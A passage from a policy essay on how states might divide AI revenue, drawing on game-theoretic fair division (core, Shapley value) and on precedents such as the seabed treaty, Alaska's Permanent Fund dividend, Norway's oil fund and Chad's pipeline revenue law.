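Revisions can also be large. Togo moved from low to lower-middle income in July 2026, mainly because a census lowered its estimated population by 11.7%. If total income stayed the same, this revision would cut Togo's payment by about 12% under equal shares per person and about 22% under the need rule with η at 1.

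### How AI gains would fall without sharing

AI will raise incomes in some countries whether or not anyone shares the profits. An OECD working paper by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), *AI Meets Trade*, estimates these gains over ten years. It first calculates how much AI raises productivity in each sector of each country:

productivity gain = gain on each task × share of tasks exposed to AI × increase in the share of firms using AI

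The gain on each task is 30%, an average from experiments on workers who used AI tools. If AI could help with 40% of the tasks in a sector, and the share of firms using it rose by 25 percentage points, productivity would rise by 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 3%.

Filippucci and colleagues then put these gains into a model of world trade. A country can benefit from AI abroad because its imports become cheaper, but its exporters also face competitors with lower prices. Imports of AI-intensive goods and services account for up to half of the gains in the OECD's Latin American and Central and Eastern European members. A country that did not adopt AI would gain only moderately from adoption elsewhere.

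The next table shows their range, from slow adoption with current capabilities to fast adoption with wider capabilities. The last column compounds the yearly figures over ten years.

| Countries | Extra growth in income per person (percentage points a year) | Extra income after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Switzerland, Luxembourg | 0.4 to 1.2 | 4% to 13% |
| India, China | 0.4 to 1.0 | 4% to 10% |
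| Indonesia, South Africa | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| Mexico, Colombia | 0.03 to 0.2 | 0.3% to 2% |

Rich countries do well when they have large finance and technology sectors and firms that adopt AI quickly. India also ranks high, so income alone does not determine the gains. Among OECD countries, differences in adoption matter more for productivity than differences in industry mix, so a country's prospects could change if its firms start using AI sooner.

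At 2023 incomes, an American would gain roughly $3,300 to $10,100 a year by the tenth year. For the whole country, that is $1.1 trillion to $3.5 trillion, or two to seven times the $500 billion being divided. An Indian would gain about $100 to $256, and an Indonesian about $24 to $123. A payment of $61 would be less than 2% of the American gain but about half to two and a half times the Indonesian gain. No formula for dividing $500 billion a year could come close to offsetting the gap between the American and Indonesian gains.

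Learning from trading partners could narrow the gap. If firms that import from countries advanced in AI learn to use it faster, productivity gains could triple in some Latin American countries and rise by 30% to 40% in several Central and Eastern European ones. These figures assume larger learning effects than earlier research found for other kinds of innovation.

The published results cover only OECD and G20 countries, which include no low-income countries. Gains in low-income countries are probably small at first, because only 23% of people there use the internet, compared with 74% worldwide, and fewer than half have electricity. If incomes there rose at Indonesia's fastest estimated rate, the gain after ten years would be about $21 per person. Equal shares would pay nearly three times that, and the need rule about twelve times.

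The model has other limits. It uses trade patterns from 2019 and assumes that AI does not change the share of people who work. The slow scenario bases its list of tasks exposed to AI on what language models could do in 2023, and none of the three scenarios assumes AI that can do most jobs. Much more capable systems could produce larger gains, or large losses for countries whose workers they replace.

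The most important omission for comparing these gains with the pot is the profits of AI producers. Filippucci and colleagues assume enough competition among producers to pass most of the benefit to users through low prices, but a $500 billion pot probably requires one or more firms with enough market power to keep enormous profits. Users would then pay more for AI and gain less than the model predicts, so adding a payment from the pot to the OECD estimates would overstate what a country receives.

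## What a formula must pay to keep major powers in

If states divided $500 billion a year among themselves, the United States would receive about $0.9 billion under a formula based on need and about $21 billion under equal shares per person. American companies would probably have earned most of the money. Some writers conclude that a fair formula is worthless if the states that can build advanced AI on their own refuse it, so shares must start from what those states could get by themselves. Others reply that the power to refuse does not entitle a state to a larger share.

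A state's outside option is what it would have if it stayed out of the agreement. Suppose the United States could collect and keep $300 billion a year in taxes on its AI companies if it stayed outside. Accepting equal shares per person would then cost it about $279 billion a year, or 1% of its national output. It spends roughly three times as much on defence, so a government might accept that cost, but only if it thought the agreement's other benefits were worth that much.

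### A three-state example

Game theorists analyse this kind of problem by listing what every possible group could earn without the rest. In an example with three states, A leads in AI, B is some way behind, and C cannot build advanced AI but has customers and electricity.

| Group | Earnings ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|
| A alone | 60 |
| B alone | 20 |
| C alone | 0 |
| A and B | 100 |
| A and C | 80 |
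| B and C | 30 |
| All three | 120 |

The core is the set of divisions that no group of states could improve on by leaving. A must get at least 60 and B at least 20. A and B must together get at least 100, which leaves at most 20 for C. By the same reasoning, B can get at most 40 and A at most 90.

An equal split gives each state 40, so A leaves and earns 60. B and C then share 30 instead of 80. Every division in the core would have given them at least 30 between them.

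The core usually contains many divisions, while the Shapley value gives a single one. Each state's share is the average of what it would add by joining the group, taken over all the orders in which the states could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 20 | 10 |
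| C, A, B | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 76.7 | 31.7 | 11.7 |

These shares lie in the core. A and B together get 108.3, more than the 100 they could earn without C, and the other groups also do better by staying. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) gives a condition that guarantees this: no state may add less to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. For instance, C adds nothing on its own, 10 when it joins B, and 20 when it joins A and B together.

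*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the Shapley value measures what each party contributes on average, while the core identifies what each can insist on. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) lists the four properties that support the Shapley value as a fair division. Only the Shapley value has all four. It shares out the whole sum, it treats equivalent parties equally, and if two sources of earnings are added together, each party's shares add up too. Finally, a party that contributes nothing does not change what the others get, so it receives nothing itself.

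### How much equality the core allows

A formula could mix the Shapley value with equal shares. In the example, A would stay if the Shapley value had a weight of at least 55%, but A and B could still gain by leaving together until the weight reached about 71%. At that weight, A gets 65.9, B 34.1 and C 20. *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (2026) shows that, in general, a group with a strong outside option sets a minimum weight for the Shapley value. If two parties can produce everything without the third, the weight has to be 100%.

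The core therefore allows C to receive anything from nothing to 20, and negotiators who wanted to help poor states could choose a figure near 20. The most equal division in the core gives A 60, B 40 and C 20. But A would gain nothing by joining under that division, so it would leave if its outside option had been even slightly underestimated.

Sometimes no division is stable. Suppose any two of three states could earn the entire sum without the third. However two of them split it, the third can offer one of them a larger share. The Shapley value gives each state a third, but any pair could earn more by leaving. In that case, a treaty would need penalties for leaving as well as a formula.

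These methods also assume that every state will eventually join. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) points out that this is far from true of environmental treaties. How much a group can earn also depends on what the states outside it do. A's 60, for example, is based on B and C continuing to buy its AI services.

### When one state controls an essential input

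C's position improves greatly if it makes equipment that the others need to produce advanced chips. In the next table, every group that includes C earns the same as before, and groups without it earn less.

| Earnings of groups without C | A's Shapley value | B's | C's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.7 | 31.7 | 11.7 |
| Halved | 60.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Reduced to zero | 43.3 | 18.3 | 58.3 |

If losing C's equipment halves the others' earnings, the equal split that A refused is in the core. A can make only 30 alone, so it prefers its equal share of 40. A and C could earn at most 80 without B, which is what an equal split gives them. Dependence between states can therefore make equal shares stable without changing what governments think is fair.

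The United States depends on other countries in this way. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that it has had to coordinate its chip technology restrictions with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Forethought judges that the United States needs its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. Even for satellites, where it had the technology and money to act alone, it needed other countries to build or permit ground stations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

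But states with this kind of control over AI are mostly rich. Such control could justify a larger share for the Netherlands but would not help Ethiopia. The control may also be temporary. If A learns to make the equipment itself, C's Shapley value falls back to 11.7, so C should want its share fixed for a long time, while A should want regular recalculation.

### Reduced risk as part of the payment

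A state can also gain safety by joining. Suppose A believes an agreement would make a dangerous race less likely, and values this at $25 billion a year. It would then stay for a payment of at least $35 billion, because 35 plus 25 equals the $60 billion it could earn alone. A would therefore accept an equal share of $40 billion.

The safety gain does not protect C's share, though. If A and B are the only states that could race, they could agree to stop without C. They would be just as safe and would earn 100 between them, compared with 80 under an equal split. C could still get no more than 20 unless it could endanger the others.

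The figure of 25 also has to be A's own estimate. A government that expects to win the race safely may put the gain at zero. If B would hold back whether or not A joined, A would be just as safe outside, so the gain would give it no reason to accept a smaller payment.

### How the seabed treaty lost the United States

The United States helped negotiate the law of the sea convention and then refused to join. President Reagan set out his conditions in January 1982 (Reagan Library 1982). He wanted assured access to seabed minerals, no forced transfer of private technology, no amendments without the Senate's consent, and a role in decisions that reflected each state's interests and financial contributions.

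The conference adopted the convention that April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. In July Reagan announced that he would not sign, noting that the states that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60% of world output (Reagan Library, 1982). In December a British minister told Parliament that Britain could not ratify the convention on the existing terms (Hansard, 1982).

Reagan's listed objections were mainly about control and access. None concerned the size of the American share of royalties, for which the convention had no formula. The United States lost little by refusing to join because, as Reagan accepted, demand did not yet justify seabed mining. It could still benefit from much of the rest of the convention, since it treats the text as a statement of customary law, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026).

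Governments rewrote the mining terms in 1994. The table compares Reagan's objections with the changes in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994).

| Objection in 1982 | Change in 1994 |
|---|---|
| Too little say in decisions | A Council seat for the country with the largest economy when the convention took effect, and a veto for groups of major consumers, investors and exporters |
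| Amendments without American approval | No special review conference with power to impose them |
| Forced transfer of technology | Developing states buy technology on commercial terms |
| Rules that deter mining | No production limits |
| No assured access | The Council needs a two-thirds vote, with a majority in every group, to reject a mining plan that its technical commission has recommended |

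The 1994 Agreement also freed members from having to finance a mine for the Seabed Authority. Developing countries thus gave up much of what they had won in 1982. The concessions persuaded most of the industrial states that had held back to join, including Britain in 1997. At least 151 parties have accepted the new terms, according to the treaty record in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994).

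The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the full Senate has never voted on ratifying it or the convention. Ratification needs two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block it. Opponents say the revision did not address their main objections. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS* objects that companies in one country would still need other governments' approval to mine. The Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years* quotes Reagan's diary from June 1982, where he wrote that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions".

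If the entry reflects his settled view, no share of the royalties would have been enough. The conditions he stated publicly suggest that he was more open to a deal. The revision came twelve years later and needed votes from different senators, so its failure doesn't show whether the same terms would have worked in 1982. Still, a formula that gives a state at least as much money as it would get outside the agreement may fail if the state's legislature objects to being bound at all.

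The United States is now using its outside option by considering applications for seabed mining under its own law. Its claim areas on the high seas rival the Seabed Authority's licences in size, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reports that The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied under American law to explore and mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, up from 25,000 in its first application. American regulators expected to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the application, and an environmental review would follow before any permit, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026).

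The United States has not joined the Authority, which has given companies from member countries such as Canada a way around it. A mine licensed only by the United States would presumably pay the Authority no royalties. AI developers could likewise avoid payments by moving to a state outside a revenue-sharing agreement, leaving less money for the states that had joined. The Metals Company, however, still has to secure plants abroad to process its minerals or develop new ones in the United States, and members of the Authority could refuse to help.

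### Shares that reward threats

Those who put fairness first object that an outside option measures power, which a state can increase by becoming more dangerous. Suppose B threatens to sabotage the data centres of any group that excludes it, causing $30 billion of damage a year. A alone would then earn 30 instead of 60, and A and C together 50 instead of 80. B's Shapley value would rise from 31.7 to 46.7, a gain of half the threatened damage, and A's would fall from 76.7 to 61.7, even though B produces nothing more than before.

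An agreement could limit this by calculating outside options as if every state obeyed the law, or by cutting off states that attack others, as Forethought's draft treaty would. Neither measure would stop a state from building a large AI programme mainly to be paid for giving it up.

The deeper objection to a formula based on what each state could earn alone is that states with nothing to offer would get nothing. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh 2026) argues that everyone, including people who did not directly contribute to advanced technology, has a moral claim to benefit materially from it. The paper stresses that global economic rules have already helped to make some countries poor. Such a formula would carry that inequality into the new shares.

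The Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, illustrate the harm of withholding a technology. They developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. The family had a very strong outside option, since it could go on profiting from the secret, but few people would say this entitled it to whatever mothers could be made to pay.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue persuasively about what people are owed, but they do not say how to make powerful states provide it. They acknowledge that their argument from human rights weakens once people's basic needs are met, and that any practical scheme must preserve incentives to innovate. In the three-state example, their argument is a good reason to give C 20 instead of 11.7, but it does not make 40 achievable.

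Excluded states can also refuse to report data centres, enforce export controls or let the leading state's companies sell to their citizens. If B and C closed their markets to A, what A earns on its own might fall from 60 to 35, and it would do better with an equal share of 40. But A could break up the alliance by offering B half of the 100 that the two could earn together, which is more than B's equal share. The threat therefore works only if B and C can bind themselves to stay together. It also usually gives the poorest states the least bargaining power, because they have the least to withhold.

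### What benefit sharing can buy

Dennis and colleagues describe several ways a leading AI state could gain from sharing benefits. It could make the benefits conditional on safety standards, much as the United States attached conditions to its help with civilian nuclear technology under the Atoms for Peace programme. Payments could also persuade a state that is behind in AI to stop racing, if its share were worth more than an uncertain chance of winning. Sharing could also win support for export controls, or reassure rivals that a dominant United States would respect their basic interests.

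If an agreement is also meant to slow a race, it matters whether states share technology or money. Giving AI technology to a lagging state may narrow the gap and encourage that state to race, according to some of the models that Dennis and colleagues cite. Money seems safer, though a government could spend it on chips. The agreement would therefore have to include monitoring of what recipients build as well as payments.

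Whether a state joins also depends on whether it believes it will be paid. In the example, B's Shapley value is 31.7, and it could earn 20 alone. If joining means giving up its AI programme, and B sees only an even chance that A will keep paying, the promise is worth about 15.8 to B, so it refuses. Even 40, the most B could receive in the core, would be worth only 20, no more than B could earn alone, so B has no reason to join.

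Governments have grounds for such doubts. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. They also warn that a leading state could restrict trade in a technology and then offer to lift the restriction as a concession, or threaten to withdraw benefits once a poorer country relied on them. A state that has closed its own AI programme would find it hard to restart quickly, so it would have a weaker alternative to the agreement after joining than before. Before giving anything up, it should insist on protection against later cuts to its share.

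## Paying people or governments, now or later

A formula could give Ethiopia 2% of AI revenues but leave open whether the money goes to the government or the people, and whether it is paid this year or in thirty years. These choices can matter as much as the percentage, because a farmer gains little if the government spends the money on its army, and a fund that pays nothing until 2050 does not help anyone who is hungry now.

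Alaska and Norway invest oil revenue in large funds. Alaska pays some of the returns to residents in cash, while Norway uses its returns to support the government's budget. Each divides money within one political community, so their experience offers evidence about how to pay out and save revenue, but cannot settle how states should divide it among themselves.

### Alaska's dividend formula

Large oil discoveries on state-owned land made Alaska's government suddenly rich. Its whole budget was $124 million in 1969, and in fiscal year 1981 its petroleum revenue alone was $3.7 billion. Legislators had quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million, and in 1976 voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund partly to prevent a repeat.

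Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least 25% of mineral royalties and similar income into the Permanent Fund's principal, which the state may invest but not spend. A later law raised this to 50% for leases signed after 1979, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*. The fund's realised earnings go into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which legislators can spend.

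The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out how state law calculates the dividend.

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years, leaving out gains on investments it has not sold, and take 21% of the total. The result cannot exceed the latest year's net income plus the balance of the earnings reserve.
2. Transfer half of this amount to a dividend account.
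3. Divide the money in that account by the number of eligible residents.

If Y₁ to Y₅ are the five years' net incomes and n is the number of eligible residents, each person receives

D = 0.5 × 0.21 × (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ + Y₄ + Y₅) / n

before some deductions, such as the cost of running the programme. Children receive the same amount as adults. Applicants generally must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay, as El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026) explains, and some people with felony convictions are ineligible.

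The fund earned $25.0 billion over a recent five-year period, and about 685,000 people receive the dividend, so the formula would pay each of them roughly $3,800. The actual dividend for 2026 is $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

### Why legislators choose the amount

Alaska followed the formula for more than thirty years. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the transfer to the dividend account from an estimated $1.362 billion to $695.65 million, so Alaskans received $1,022 each, about half what they had expected.

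A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, without a yearly vote that a governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids setting aside state revenue for a special purpose, and the court held that the 1976 exception did not cover the use of the fund's income. The dividend therefore needs a new appropriation every year.

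A 2018 law then limited the total that the state may withdraw each year. The limit was initially 5.25% of the fund's average market value over the first five of the preceding six fiscal years (Alaska Statutes, *Sec. 37.13.140. Income*, 2018), and is now 5%. The average for the 2027 fiscal year is $79.9 billion, so the state may withdraw $4.0 billion.

That withdrawal has to pay for both dividends and public services. It supplies more than 55% of the state's general-purpose revenue, but the old dividend formula, which remains in law, would take about $2.6 billion of the $4.0 billion. Each year, legislators therefore negotiate a dividend smaller than the formula requires. A Senate committee has proposed replacing the formula, which the state has not followed since 2015, with one that gives 75% of the withdrawal to the state and 25% to dividends, according to the Juneau Empire's *With bipartisan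 support, Alaska Senate panel again proposes new ‘75/25’ PFD formula*.

In April 2026 the Alaska House considered a Permanent Fund dividend of about $3,800, which would have taken nearly $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account. It settled on about $1,500, which would have cost roughly $1 billion, or 15% of general-purpose funds, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). Senate leaders wanted $1,000. One of them, Bert Stedman, argued that the state should repair schools that were "literally falling apart" before it paid larger dividends, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026).

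Economists say that dividend cuts hurt low-income Alaskans most and work much like a regressive tax, KTOO reports. If the state cuts each person's dividend by $1,000, a family of four loses 10% of its income if it earns $40,000, but 1% if it earns $400,000. Senate President Gary Stevens argued that the fund's support for public services is a kind of dividend, because Alaskans would otherwise have to pay an income or sales tax. That is a fair point, but an income tax would take more from richer families, so paying for schools by cutting the dividend is harder on poor ones.

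Elections also seem to affect the amount. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The dividend fell from $1,702 in 2024, an election year, to $1,000 in 2025. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the 2025 payment was the smallest in the programme's history, adjusted for inflation.

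The fund has done better than the dividend. It was worth $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). It made $10.1 billion over the previous year, including unrealised gains, while new royalties added only $535 million to the principal. But the legislature did not approve the transfer of about $1.5 billion that would have protected the principal from that year's inflation.

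Alaska's legislators have left alone the fund's principal, which the constitution protects, but they have not kept to the dividend formula or the inflation transfer, which rest on ordinary law and yearly votes. States that want dependable AI payments should therefore write the payment rule into the treaty and make it hard to amend. If negotiators could revise the rule each year, they would probably depart from it, as Alaska's legislators did with the dividend formula.

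### Equal dividends and length of residence

Alaska first planned to pay longer-term residents more. Its 1980 law gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state, so someone who had lived there since then would get $1,050. Two residents who had moved to Alaska in 1978 challenged the law, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982).

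Alaska argued that the unequal payments would encourage people to stay, encourage careful management of the fund, and reward residents' past contributions. The court answered that paying people for the years before 1980 could not influence where they had lived then. It also held that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate aim for a state, because the same reasoning would allow Alaska to set university fees or taxes by length of residence.

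Alaska's argument about careful management is the most relevant to AI. The state feared that if newcomers would later get equal shares, existing residents would demand high payouts and risky investments before the population grew. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted for the sake of argument that larger payments for future years of residence might reduce this pressure, but it saw no reason to reward the previous 21 years. Founding members of an AI agreement could be similarly tempted to spend the revenue before more states joined.

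The ruling applies the equal protection clause of the American constitution, so it does not bind countries negotiating a treaty. The objection to rewarding past contributions also applies less strongly to Forethought's draft treaty, because founders pay for most of their equity. Alaska, by contrast, had not measured what anyone contributed. One Alaskan legislator pointed out that newcomers had supplied the skill and money to build the oil pipeline, yet they would have received the smallest dividends. A treaty that gave founders a permanent bonus merely for signing first would be open to much the same complaint.

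After the ruling, Alaska paid everyone the same amount, beginning with $1,000 in 1982.

### Work and poverty

A common objection to cash payments is that people will stop working. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested this in Alaska. Nearly every Alaskan gets the state's dividend, so they could not compare recipients with similar Alaskans who received nothing. Instead, they compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights to match Alaska's employment and characteristics such as age, education and industry before the dividend began.

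They then compared employment in the real Alaska and the constructed one after 1982. To check whether any difference could be due to chance, they repeated the comparison for every other state and for other starting years, as though each state had introduced a dividend.

Alaska's dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some people may have cut their hours, while others who would otherwise have had no job may have taken part-time work. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

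Jones and Marinescu think dividend spending in local shops and services created jobs, which offset any tendency to work less. Earlier research on lottery winners implied that the extra income alone would cut Alaska's employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points, and research on local spending implied that the purchases would raise it by about 1.0. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly. A 2018 study by Feinberg and Kuehn, which used changes in the dividend from year to year and differences in family size, found that people worked fewer hours, but its method does not capture the jobs that statewide spending may create.

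The average family received about $3,900 a year, too little to live on. The study is therefore good evidence that a modest, permanent payment need not reduce employment much, but weak evidence about a payment meant to replace the wages of people who lose their jobs to AI.

The dividend has also reduced poverty. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, finds that it lowered the poverty rate of rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28% to less than 22%. Without it, up to 15% of Alaska's children would live in poor families instead of 10%. The effect has weakened since 2000 because the dividend, adjusted for inflation, has fallen. If these figures come from subtracting the dividend from families' incomes, they assume that people would have earned the same amount without it, which the employment findings make fairly plausible.

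### Norway's spending rule

Norway saves much more of its oil money. All of the state's net income from petroleum goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests it abroad. The fund holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect. Alaska's fund has about $124,000 per resident.

Norway's fund transfers money to the government's budget rather than to individual citizens, and parliament decides how to spend it. Under the spending rule, the government should over time use only the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government estimates at about 3%. It can use more in a recession and less in a boom. In its 2026 budget, the government planned to use about 580 billion kroner (nearly $60 billion), or roughly 2.8% of the fund. That is more than $10,000 per Norwegian, most of it provided as services that people would otherwise pay for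 through taxes or fees.

Norway's rule is a political guideline that parliament could drop at any time, yet governments have broadly followed it. Alaska's dividend formula has stronger legal force, but legislators ignore it. Legal force seems to matter less where parties agree on a rule's purpose and voters trust the government with the money. States sharing AI revenue would have less reason to trust one another than Norwegian parties do, so they would need stronger legal protection than Norway has.

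Alaska's cash dividend and Norway's budget transfers also create different political pressures. Alaskans can see immediately when their payment falls, but they can more easily overlook a school that the state fails to repair. Norwegians have no personal payment to defend, so they have to judge how well their government spends all of the money.

### Saving ten years of AI revenue

Norway saves because its oil will run out. AI revenue could also disappear, for example if competition drove down prices. Suppose a fund receives $500 billion at the end of each year for ten years, after which the revenue stops. If it saves everything and earns 3% a year after inflation, it will have

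500 × (1.03¹⁰ − 1) / 0.03 = about $5,732 billion

or $5.7 trillion. Spending 3% of this each year would provide about $172 billion indefinitely without reducing the fund's real value. Following Norway's approach, it could also start spending the 3% return as soon as it had some savings.

The table compares the choices in constant prices, with the world's population held at 8.22 billion.

| Choice | During the ten years | Every year afterwards | Later payment per person |
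|---|---|---|---|
| Pay out everything | $500 billion a year | nothing | nothing |
| Pay half and save half | $250 billion a year | $86 billion | $10 |
| Save everything but spend the yearly return | rises from nothing to $135 billion a year | $150 billion | $18 |
| Save everything and spend nothing | nothing | $172 billion | $21 |

Paying out everything would give each person $61 a year for ten years. If the fund saved everything, its later payments would take about 29 years to add up to the same $5 trillion. Most people alive today could receive more in total by waiting, but many old and very poor people would die before that happened.

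Saving is harder to justify if AI revenue continues. The fund would then be holding back money from people now to pay people who will receive AI money anyway, and who may be much richer. The progressivity parameter from the need rule, η, helps to show when waiting makes sense. Let r be the fund's yearly return and g the yearly growth of the recipients' income per person, both after inflation. A dollar saved for a year becomes 1 + r dollars, but each is worth less to people whose incomes have grown. Saving does more good only if

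1 + r > (1 + g)^η

With η at 1 and a return of 3% a year, saving the money does more good than paying it now if recipients' incomes grow by less than 3% a year. A dollar saved for 20 years does about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar paid now if incomes grow by 1% a year, and about two-thirds as much if they grow by 5%. If AI makes poor countries grow quickly, they should get the money early.

This calculation ignores what the recipients could do with the money. A family that can earn 10% a year by buying better seed or a sewing machine should not have to wait while a fund earns 3%. A government that pays 9% interest on its debts should not have to wait either, because repaying them would save it more than the fund earns. These are strong reasons to pay poor countries sooner than rich ones.

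A very fast payout can still cause problems. With a $500 billion pot, the need rule would give low-income countries payments averaging 31% of their income. A government might not find enough teachers, builders or competent managers to use such a sum well in the first year. A large inflow of foreign money can also push up the exchange rate and make a country's exports too expensive. Phasing in the payments over several years would reduce both problems without withholding the money for decades.

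Saving the money also exposes it to market losses. If the $5.7 trillion fund lost a fifth of its value, a 3% withdrawal would fall from $172 billion to about $138 billion. Basing withdrawals on the fund's average value over five years, as Alaska does, would keep the first year's withdrawal at about $165 billion. The fund should also hold few AI shares, because their prices would probably fall when payments from AI companies did.

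If the fund earned 3% a year while paying out 5%, the first annual payment would be about $287 billion, but the fund would lose nearly half its real value within thirty years. Politicians would get credit for the large early payments and leave their successors a smaller fund.

States would also have to decide whether to save together or in separate accounts. With separate accounts, a poor state could spend its share while a rich one saved, and a change in the allocation formula would not affect money already credited. But whoever holds the accounts could still freeze them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so states outside their alliances might insist on immediate payment.

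### Chad's agreement with the World Bank

In Chad, the World Bank tried to control how a weak government spent its oil revenue. Oil companies wanted to build a pipeline from southern Chad through Cameroon to the coast, and they sought the Bank's support because Chad was very poor and had a long history of civil war. As a condition of this support, Chad passed a law in 1999 that set out how it would use the revenue. The Bank approved its loans in 2000.

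Royalties and dividends from the first oil fields went into an account in London. Of every $100, the law put $10 into a fund for future generations and assigned $72 to priorities such as health, education and rural development. The government could spend $13.50 freely, and the region that produced the oil received $4.50. A committee that included representatives of civil society had to approve the spending.

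Chad's law did not cover company taxes, which grew as the oil price rose, or revenue from later oil fields. The government also used part of an early bonus from the oil companies to buy weapons.

Chad began exporting oil in 2003. By late 2005 the government faced an armed rebellion, and parliament changed the law to abolish the fund for future generations, add security to the list of priorities and increase the share the government could spend freely. In January 2006 the World Bank suspended its loans and had the London account frozen. Chad threatened to stop the flow of oil. In a compromise that July, Chad promised to spend 70% of its budget on reducing poverty, but it did not keep to the terms. In September 2008 Chad repaid the roughly $66 million it still owed for the project, and the Bank withdrew.

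The World Bank could influence Chad only while Chad needed its money. Once oil revenue was far larger than the debt, the government could afford to repay the debt and leave. An AI fund would start in a stronger position because it would pay out the money itself and could stop. It would lose some of this advantage if the recipient controlled something the other members needed, as Chad controlled the oil.

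Stopping the payments would also punish people who had no say in the government's behaviour. If the AI money paid for a fifth of a country's clinics, the fund's managers would hesitate to cut it off, and the government would know this.

Governments can also easily evade conditions on spending without breaking them. Suppose a government spends $200 million of its own money on schools and receives $100 million more that it may use only for schools. It can then move $80 million of its own money to the army. Auditors will find that every dollar of AI money went to schools, but total school spending has risen by only $20 million. To detect this, the fund would have to monitor the whole budget, which is much more intrusive than monitoring its own payments.

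### Paying citizens directly

A fund could pay people directly instead of their governments, as the Windfall Trust proposes to do worldwide. Officials would have fewer chances to steal the money, and recipients could decide what they needed. At $61 per person a year, a household of seven in a low-income country would receive $427, about 7% of the average household's income there.

In an experiment in western Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in randomly chosen villages. The payments were worth over 15% of the local economy. Recipients spent more, and so did neighbours who had received nothing, because the money passed through local businesses. Prices rose by only about 0.1%. These villages could buy goods from the rest of Kenya, though, so prices might rise more if every village in a country received money at once.

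Another danger is that inflation reduces what the payments can buy. In 2011 Iran introduced payments worth 29% of the median family's income to compensate people for cuts to energy subsidies, but inflation quickly eroded their real value, according to Berman (2018). Iran's inflation had other causes too, including sanctions, so this case does not prove that cash payments cause inflation. An AI dividend should still be fixed in a stable currency or adjusted for local prices.

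Cash also cannot easily provide things that people have to buy together. If there is no electricity grid, a family cannot use a $61 payment to connect to one. A village of 1,000 people would receive $61,000 in total, which could help build a clinic or a road, but each household would gain by keeping its money and letting the others contribute. A competent and reasonably honest government can solve this problem through taxes.

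Supporters of direct payment argue that it could improve governments too. If officials had to tax the money back before spending it, citizens might watch how it was spent more closely than they watch the spending of oil money that never passes through their hands. Alaska offers some support for this, since voters follow the dividend closely and legislators respond in election years. But Alaskans seem to watch the size of their payments more closely than the condition of their schools, so their attention does not always improve public services.

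Paying everyone directly would be difficult. Around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and many of the poorest have no bank account or mobile phone. Someone would need to register births and deaths, decide who receives a child's money, and stop officials from inventing recipients. A register based on fingerprints or iris scans could prevent many false claims, but it would also give an abusive government a list of its citizens and a way to identify them.

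The cost of registering and paying each person makes direct payment unsuitable for a small pot. At $2 per person a year, the total would be about $16 billion, which is 3% of a $500 billion pot but a third of a $50 billion one. If the pot were much smaller than $50 billion, a common fund for shared projects, like the one planned for seabed royalties, would be more sensible.

Paying people directly still leaves their government some control. It licenses the banks and mobile networks that carry the money, so it can block payments to a rebellious region. It can also offset the payments with a new tax or welfare cuts. But it would have to do this openly, and people would know what they had lost, whereas theft from the treasury can stay hidden for years.

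### Sovereignty and reaching people

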